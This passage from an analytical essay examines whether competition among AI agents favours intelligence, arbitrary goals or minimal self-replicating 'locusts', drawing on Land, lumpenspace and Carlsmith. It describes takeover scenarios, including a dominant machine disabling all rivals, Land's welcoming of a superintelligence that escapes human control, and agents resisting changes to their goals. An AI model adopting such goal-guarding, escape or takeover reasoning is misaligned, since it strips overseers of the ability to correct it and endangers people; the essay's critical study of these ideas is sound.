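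Yudkowsky's essay *Thou Art Godshatter* offers a general explanation for this curiosity. Evolution couldn't give animals the goal of leaving descendants, because their brains couldn't work out which actions would achieve it. Instead, animals evolved to enjoy things that had usually gone with reproduction, such as sweet food, sex, allies and discovering important truths. When people later became able to reason about distant consequences, they used that ability to get more of what they already enjoyed. They invented chocolate and contraception, and they learned because they enjoyed learning.

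Mathematics suits a drive for surprise particularly well. Nagel notes that general theories create new chances to be surprised, because a general claim can have unexpected counterexamples. A mathematician who has just proved a theorem about all prime numbers has many new questions she can pursue at her desk. Like the television with the random channels, mathematics can keep surprising her, but she also learns from it.

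Selection can act only on curiosity as a whole, so an interest that reduces the number of children people have can persist. Suppose that one curious person in 1,000 becomes a pure mathematician and has half as many children as other people. This reduces the average number of children among curious people by only 0.05%. If curiosity helps the other curious people find food or learn a trade, and so increases their average by slightly more than that, it will still spread. Selection could favor a form of curiosity that excluded number theory only if a suitable mutation arose and did not harm the rest of the drive. Even then, the advantage would be so small that it would take thousands of generations to have much effect.

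So a drive can outgrow its function in the sense that people keep following it where it no longer helps them reproduce, and value what they find even when they know it doesn't help. The drive is still subject to natural selection. And although people have come to value knowledge in this way, it doesn't follow that every intelligent agent would come to value knowledge or intelligence for its own sake.

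A calculating agent might study pure mathematics too, if past experience suggested that enough theorems eventually prove useful. Once further theorems were unlikely to help with anything else it wanted, it would stop proving them, while a human mathematician might be glad to have so many left. In another of Soares and Yudkowsky's examples, a machine that wants only to eat tasty cheesecake treats recipes the same way. It spends a million years and a galaxy's resources trying every plausible kind, then makes the best one forever and never experiments again.

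## Would competition favour intelligence itself, or the cheapest replicator?

On his blog in the 2010s, the philosopher Nick Land argued that the only goal that can survive long competition between intelligent agents is intelligence itself. In his view, a machine that stopped experimenting once it had found the best cheesecake would lose to a rival that kept getting smarter. If he is right, empirical orthogonality is false, because competition would not leave the most intelligent agents with arbitrary goals. Some of his critics instead expect competition to favour agents with just enough intelligence to copy themselves.

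### The will to think

Bostrom expects most agents to share certain instrumental goals, such as staying in existence and acquiring resources. Land calls these Omohundro drives, after the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, who described them. He thinks they are the only final goals that matter, because nature has never produced a final goal except by exaggerating an instrumental one. He says the greatest of them is the drive to become more intelligent, since it helps with all the others.

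He adds that thinking is something an agent does, so it happens only if something moves the agent to do it. In *Book review*, a discussion of Land's collected posts, Jessica Taylor describes this "will-to-think" as a drive to reflect and improve oneself, which includes reflecting on one's values. Land calls the alternative intentional stupidity and expects it to lose in a fight. Suppose two machines could each become more intelligent by rewriting themselves, at the risk of changing their goals. If one refuses in order to protect its goal and the other accepts, Land expects the second to win.

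Land illustrates the choice with a new version of Gandhi's pill. Unlike the original, which had a predictable effect, this pill would make Gandhi far more intelligent but might also change his values in ways he can't foresee, because only someone who had taken it could follow the reasoning. Gandhi must therefore decide whether he trusts anything more than intelligence. Land thinks anyone who does is in an impossible position, since they can't defend their answer without relying on thought.

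This last step is weak. Gandhi can trust his own reasoning and still doubt that a much cleverer successor would care about the same people. One of Taylor's readers also pointed out that Gandhi has more than two options. He could look for a safer way to become more intelligent, or first work out what keeping his values would mean. Taylor replied that the pill is only an illustration, and that in practice thinking hard about such questions changes people's values. That supports her view that intelligence affects goals, but it doesn't show that everyone's goals change in the same direction.

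Critics have also accused Land of assuming that a mind has room for only one ultimate goal. A more sympathetic reader takes him to mean that the drive to think needn't be final, but that a system can't stay intelligent if some other drive regularly overrides it. On this reading, a paperclip maximiser could have a will to think for billions of years and start making paperclips only near the end of the universe. The same reader says its plan might fail if one part of the machine scores possible futures by a simple rule while the other parts become more intelligent, develop drives of their own and find ways around the scorer. People do something similar with contraception. This is a plausible way for a machine to lose its original goal, but the new drives could be for almost anything.

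Land also notes that large, independent-minded brains appeared only in the last few million years, and infers that natural selection can hardly ever make a powerful mind serve a fixed purpose. A simpler explanation for their late appearance is that brains use a lot of energy, as the experiments on flies and fish suggest, and a larger one may bring little benefit until animals can learn from one another. Another defender compared a thermostat, a mosquito, a rat, a chimpanzee and a human, and observed that curiosity increases with intelligence. But all the animals in this comparison evolved under conditions in which curiosity could help them survive, so they provide little evidence about agents with a different history.

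### The argument of April 2026

The pseudonymous blogger lumpenspace published a more careful version, *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, in April 2026. Lumpenspace accepts weak orthogonality and agrees that a brilliant paperclip maximiser could exist, and that a machine could understand human morality perfectly without adopting it. But lumpenspace rejects the expectation that a machine able to reflect on and improve itself would keep a narrow goal it happened to acquire in training.

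Instead, lumpenspace proposes that competition among self-improving agents in complicated surroundings systematically favours goals that lead an agent to become more intelligent, keep its options open and extend its world model. The reason is that intelligence helps in many ways of life, unlike an adaptation such as a claw, and can also improve the methods by which an agent adapts.

A narrow goal, by contrast, would be a burden. To conquer its rivals, a paperclip maximiser would have to learn physics, biology, economics and strategy. Meanwhile it would have to:

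- keep a clear idea of what a paperclip is, however much its ontology changed;
- go on wanting paperclips after discovering that it wants them only because of an accident in its training;
- refuse changes to itself that would make its motives more useful;
- defend itself against competitors with no such commitments.

lumpenspace accepts that a machine could do all this, but argues that in a ruthless race the extra work might be enough to make it lose.

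The post also uses people as evidence. Evolution gave us drives for food, sex and status, but an alien would struggle to infer those drives from a particle accelerator or a rocket launch. A drive to explore the next valley has grown into a project to map the radiation left over from the early universe. These examples show that goals can change a great deal when an intelligent agent pursues them, but they are weaker evidence about the direction of change. The post mentions people who ruin their lives over chess, and others have founded monasteries or devoted themselves to the memory of dead strangers. Few of them have made greater intelligence their final goal, so human history fits Taylor's obliqueness thesis better than it fits Land's claim that goals converge.

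lumpenspace lists five findings that would count against the argument:

- More capable models keep exactly the goals they were trained for, even through major changes of ontology.
- Systems that modify themselves protect arbitrary inherited goals and show no drift towards keeping their options open.
- In complex environments, agents devoted to intelligence routinely lose to agents with rigid, narrow goals.
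- Reflection doesn't tend to unsettle narrow goals, in people or in AIs.
- A single dominant agent fixes a narrow goal in place before selection can act on it.

The list makes the argument easier to test than Land's, although the post reports no experiments. Researchers could study the third item with simulated agents, but the result would depend on the environment they chose. Evidence on the fourth is mixed, since people keep some goals and abandon others when their ontology changes. Evidence on the fifth would come too late to be useful. The experiments on language models in an earlier section didn't measure whether models that reflect or compete drift towards valuing intelligence, so they don't settle the question either.

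### Possible designs and likely survivors

Several readers complained that the post attacks a claim nobody believes. One critic said that even the strong form of the orthogonality thesis concerns only a designer who understands intelligence deeply and works without competitors. He called it trivially false that competition would produce every goal equally often.

He was right that the post's title claims too much. A defender of strong orthogonality can count the effort of translating a goal into a new ontology as part of the goal's difficulty. Strong orthogonality could therefore be true even if lumpenspace is right about the burden, and the argument is about empirical orthogonality. Another reader advised him to use only that term.

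But some people do seem to hold the view that the post attacks. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* criticises the slide from "possible" to "uncorrelated" discussed earlier. In an informal poll that came up in the dispute, 14 of 16 respondents thought the thesis meant that intelligence and goals had no relationship, or only an extremely weak one. One critic also endorsed the conclusion directly, seeing a significant risk that an agent would become superintelligent while still pursuing a valueless goal, though he said this also rested on arguments other than orthogonality.

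His reason was that selection doesn't always decide what agents want, especially over a limited time or when another powerful force interferes. For example, natural selection would not have produced pugs, which have trouble breathing, but breeders wanted flat faces. Developers choose what AI systems learn from and which systems to copy, so their choices could matter more than competition between the systems. Selection would then favour whatever developers and their customers like, which might not be a love of intelligence.

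### The burden of a narrow goal

An older forum post, *Natural selection defeats the orthogonality thesis*, explains the burden more simply. Making paperclips uses resources, so an AI that stopped would survive better and eventually displace those that kept making them. The post compares giving an AI an initial goal to balancing a pencil on its point, because the slightest disturbance will knock the pencil over and it won't right itself.

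A small burden adds up. If one AI turns 1% of its resources into paperclips in every round of growth and is otherwise identical to its rival, it will be about 37% of the rival's size after 100 rounds and less than 1% after 500. But a sensible paperclip maximiser would spend everything on growth and defence, just like its rival, until it was safe to make paperclips.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith discusses this reply in *Video and transcript of talk on "Can goodness compete?"* (2025). He draws on Paul Christiano's *strategy-stealing assumption* that an agent with good values has no inherent disadvantage because it can copy whatever its rivals do. In his example, a utilitarian and a paperclip maximiser compete and behave identically until the end, when one uses the resources to create happiness and the other to make paperclips. If this assumption is right, an agent that values intelligence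 only as a means can match one that values it for its own sake.

lumpenspace anticipates the objection and answers that it shows only that an agent can behave curiously without valuing curiosity. It doesn't show which kind of agent will last once it starts to reflect on its goals, change its ontology and meet things it could not have predicted. The last of these is the best point, but as Soares and Yudkowsky argued about curiosity, a machine could investigate widely as a matter of policy while still wanting something else.

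The machine must still protect its goal. Storing a definition of a paperclip takes almost no memory, and the machine can delay some questions about the definition until it is ready to start production. Checking that each rewritten version of itself has the same goal probably takes more work, but the post doesn't estimate how much.

A machine devoted to intelligence would face the same problem. Intelligence is no more a basic ingredient of physics than paperclips are, and the trouble with Legg and Hutter's measure suggests that it is harder to define than they are. If the machine wanted its successors to keep pursuing intelligence, it would have to check them too. Only agents that don't care what their successors want could avoid this work. Carlsmith lists this as one way the strategy-stealing assumption could fail, since such agents would avoid the effort others put into preventing their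 values from changing. So competition may favour agents that protect no goal at all, which is not what Land expects.

Some defenders of the orthodox view also agree that keeping a goal through self-improvement takes great care, which is one reason they expect it to be hard to make an AI that keeps good goals. They can accept that an early AI would lose its original goal, as long as it might later settle on another equally arbitrary one. To rule this out, Land's side has to show that goals drift towards intelligence in particular.

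### Why the winner might be simple

The main objection in the comments came from a reader who thought Land's followers had overlooked bounded rationality. All thinking uses negentropy, which here means roughly energy that can do useful work. Selection therefore works against long calculations, detailed world models and any other intelligence an agent doesn't need, and something fairly stupid can outcompete something clever. The reader suggested that this helps explain why animals fall short of perfect rationality and why evolution took so long to produce humans.

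He agreed that history shows a trend towards more intelligence, because at various points cleverer creatures gained access to new sources of energy or learned to use old ones more efficiently. But the known laws of physics don't guarantee there will always be another source. Once agents had discovered every useful technology, the winners might be "locusts", self-copying space probes with just enough intelligence to spread from star to star and use up the available energy. Because thinking takes energy, he thought Land's own reasoning about selection might even make locusts the most natural outcome.

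Another reader made a similar point about ants, which have been enormously successful because they are well adapted to their surroundings. Small digital agents might do even better, since they could copy themselves with almost no resources and steal useful mechanisms from competitors much more reliably than animals can exchange genes. Huge numbers of simple, fast-changing agents could then defeat a few brilliant ones. The reply was that ants aren't competing with us for control of the universe, and that if they were, we could change their environment faster than they could adapt. That may be true of ants, but people have had mixed results trying this with mosquitoes and bacteria.

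The argument about locusts drew three main replies. One reader pointed out that intelligence also gains negentropy, which is why detailed models and careful thinking are worth having. On this view, selection obviously removes unnecessary intelligence, so the argument depends on how much intelligence is necessary. The same reader observed that the species that thinks most has taken control of most of the energy on Earth, so the burden of proof should fall on those who expect simple agents to win. This depends on what we count as winning. People control more energy than any other animal, but bacteria outnumber and outweigh us by a wide margin.

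A second reply was that competition happens at many levels and produces an ecosystem with both simple and clever agents. In a war between civilisations in space, having more probes wouldn't help much if the strategy was bad, so the winning side would probably use many easily built machines directed by a few very intelligent ones. Finally, lumpenspace distinguished between being able to think and thinking constantly. A more intelligent agent can reserve lengthy thought for when it helps.

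### Ten units against eight

A made-up example shows what these replies depend on. Suppose two types of agent live off the same energy sources. The clever type gathers 10 units a season and uses 4 for thinking. The simple type gathers 8 and uses 1. Then suppose someone discovers a new source, worth 3 units a season, that only the clever type can reach.

| | Gathered | Spent on thinking | Left for growth |
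|---|---|---|---|
| Clever type, old sources | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| Simple type, old sources | 8 | 1 | 7 |
| Clever type, with the new source | 13 | 4 | 9 |
| Simple type, with the new source out of reach | 8 | 1 | 7 |

With only the old sources, the simple type wins, although the clever type gathers more. If both start with equal numbers and each grows in proportion to what it has left, the simple type will outnumber the clever type by almost five to one after ten seasons. With the new source, the clever type will instead outnumber the simple type by about twelve to one.

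If the source runs out after those ten seasons, the simple type will catch up in about 16 more. The clever type can stay ahead only if it keeps finding new sources quickly enough or uses its temporary lead to change the conditions of the competition. Intelligence has often opened up new resources, but nobody knows how many more there are or how long they will last, so the two sides can look at the same history and predict different futures.

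Clever agents could also gain energy by taking it from simple ones. Suppose that whenever the two meet, a clever agent with 6 units takes 2 from a simple agent with 7, leaving them with 8 and 5. The clever population will then grow faster whatever the mixture of the two types, even if no agent discovers a new source of energy. The possibility of conflict therefore makes it less likely that simple agents would take over once everything useful was known, though they might also evolve defences that use little energy.

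The distinction lumpenspace draws between capacity and constant thinking matters too. Suppose the clever type can switch off most of its thinking when there is nothing new to find. It then gathers 8 units, like the simple type, and spends 1, plus another half a unit to maintain the idle machinery. That leaves 6.5, compared with the simple type's 7. If the new source is available only in some seasons, the clever type will do better on average when the source appears in more than a fifth of them. If it couldn't switch off, the source would have to appear in more than a third. The distinction therefore makes intelligence easier to justify, but the simple type would still win if the source never appeared, because the clever type must maintain abilities it isn't using.

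The example also shows a problem for Land. An agent that loved intelligence for its own sake would sometimes think more than was useful. Suppose that, with the new source available, it spends 6 units on thinking instead of 4 and gathers only half a unit more. It is left with 7.5, while the agent that treats thinking as a means keeps 9. Selection favours more intelligence only while the extra thinking brings in more than it uses. Beyond that point, a love of intelligence is a disadvantage, just as a love of paperclips is. The agent that loves intelligence might still win if agents usually underestimated how useful thinking would be, but Land's argument works only if this remains true however intelligent they become.

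### Locusts that cannot be bargained with

Carlsmith uses the word "locust" slightly differently, for agents that value only growing and consuming resources as fast as possible. They would become extremely intelligent if that helped them grow. They threaten the strategy-stealing assumption because they have no use for the resources they gather except further growth.

Suppose a group of agents reaches a galaxy and could travel 1% faster to the next one by burning nearly everything in this one. A paperclip maximiser would be very reluctant, because it wants to turn the galaxy into paperclips, and a utilitarian would also want to use the galaxy for something. Locusts would burn it at once, and on a journey of 100 million years they would arrive about a million years sooner.

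Carlsmith distinguishes the locusts' race from an ordinary wasteful one. Two groups racing to claim galaxies they want to use might burn resources that both would rather keep, just as two countries in an arms race might both prefer smaller arsenals. Each would gain from an agreement to slow down, and better technology might make such agreements easier to enforce. Locusts would gain nothing from an agreement, because all they want is to burn resources and grow.

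Locusts could therefore win the competition, and their final goal is neither paperclips nor intelligence. How much they could take depends on facts about space travel that nobody knows. If a galaxy is easier to defend than to invade, slower settlers could keep whatever they reached first. Carlsmith has met people who are confident that defence is easier, but he is unsure. A reader of his talk guessed that doing nothing about locusts would lose about 20% of the future's value on average, and added that serious precautions would be necessary if defence turned out to be hard. The estimate is informal, but someone who accepts it could take the danger seriously without thinking that locusts are likely to take everything.

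### A single dominant agent

All these arguments depend on competition continuing. lumpenspace admits that a machine with a foolish goal might need to win only once. If it grew quickly enough, it could defeat or disable all its rivals and then stop anything new from arising. lumpenspace treats this as the crux of the dispute, and answers that the machine would still need intelligence to repair itself, control its descendants, watch for new threats and prepare for dangers it couldn't fully predict.

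This is a good reason to expect a dominant agent to stay intelligent, but not to expect it to give up its goal. It would value intelligence as a means of protecting its paperclips. It could also survive while being inefficient. In the example, the clever type lost because it had 6 units left and the simple type had 7. If there were no simple type, the clever one could use another 5 units to guard its goal and live on the remaining one, and nothing would overtake it. Selection needs variants that reproduce at different rates, and a dominant agent would have strong reason to prevent them.

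The post also argues that such an agent is contradictory, because it would have to be reflective enough to conquer the world but never notice that its goal was an accident of training. But the agent could easily notice this and not mind. Knowing that evolution gave them their love for their children rarely makes parents love them less. To give up paperclips, the machine would need some other standard by which an accidental goal was bad, as Häggström argued about the Go program.

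One reader of an early draft thought the whole question depended on whether an agent could dominate the world and keep the same goal permanently. She believed this was impossible for some goals, because they contain hidden contradictions that would emerge as the agent pursued them. But she thought an engineer could express certain narrow goals in a formal language and build them permanently into a computer chip. In her view, the only real obstacles would be time, money and the danger that somebody would attack before the work was finished.

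How long the competition lasted before one agent won would also matter. A small handicap makes little difference in a single race, as Christiano estimated, but can be fatal over hundreds of them. So if one agent could take control within a few years, its goal might depend mostly on luck and how people had trained it. If competition lasted for millions of years, Land's argument and the argument about locusts would both become more relevant. A machine that was still competing could try to shorten the competition by making a treaty with its rivals that included a promise to protect one another's goals.

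### What wins and what is good

Land also holds that everything we value came from a long and brutal process of selection, and that what is good for intelligence is good for us. He welcomes the idea of a superintelligent machine that escapes human control and turns the solar system into computing machinery. lumpenspace doesn't promise that the winner would be kind to people, but doubts that a universe without us would have to be worthless. If value lies in richer thought, understanding and beauty, human brains may not be the only things that can produce it.

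We can accept that selection produced our values without approving of whatever it produces next, since it produced parasites as well as sympathy and music. Carlsmith starts by observing that power and goodness are different concepts, even if they sometimes go together in practice. He worries that intense competition might remove consciousness, leisure and concern for the weak because they interfere with work. An unconscious worker that did the same job with less energy would have an advantage, however much we regretted its taking over.

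Anyone who shares Land's enthusiasm has to decide whether a future is good because competition produces it or because it contains more thought. On the first view, a universe full of locusts, the mindless probes, would be good too. The commenter who raised the objection thought some of Land's followers would have to accept this, and mentioned an early version of the "effective accelerationist" movement that treated the production of entropy as the goal of the universe. On the second view, the probes would be a disaster, and someone who held it should be willing to limit competition to prevent them.

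Critics of Land could make the same choice for different reasons. One critic was glad for people to become much more intelligent, but only because the greater intelligence would then belong to beings with human concerns. A sympathetic reader of Land answered that he valued intelligence wherever it occurred, and thought dogs would matter as much as people if they were as clever. They disagreed about what is worth wanting, and could have done so even if they had agreed about who would win.

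Carlsmith's main remedy for values that can't compete is to prevent or restrict the competition that would eliminate them. This would require enough power to stop locusts from arising or spreading. The people or machines with that power would be close to the single dominant agent that lumpenspace worries about. If they fixed the wrong goal in place, no competitor would be left to displace it.
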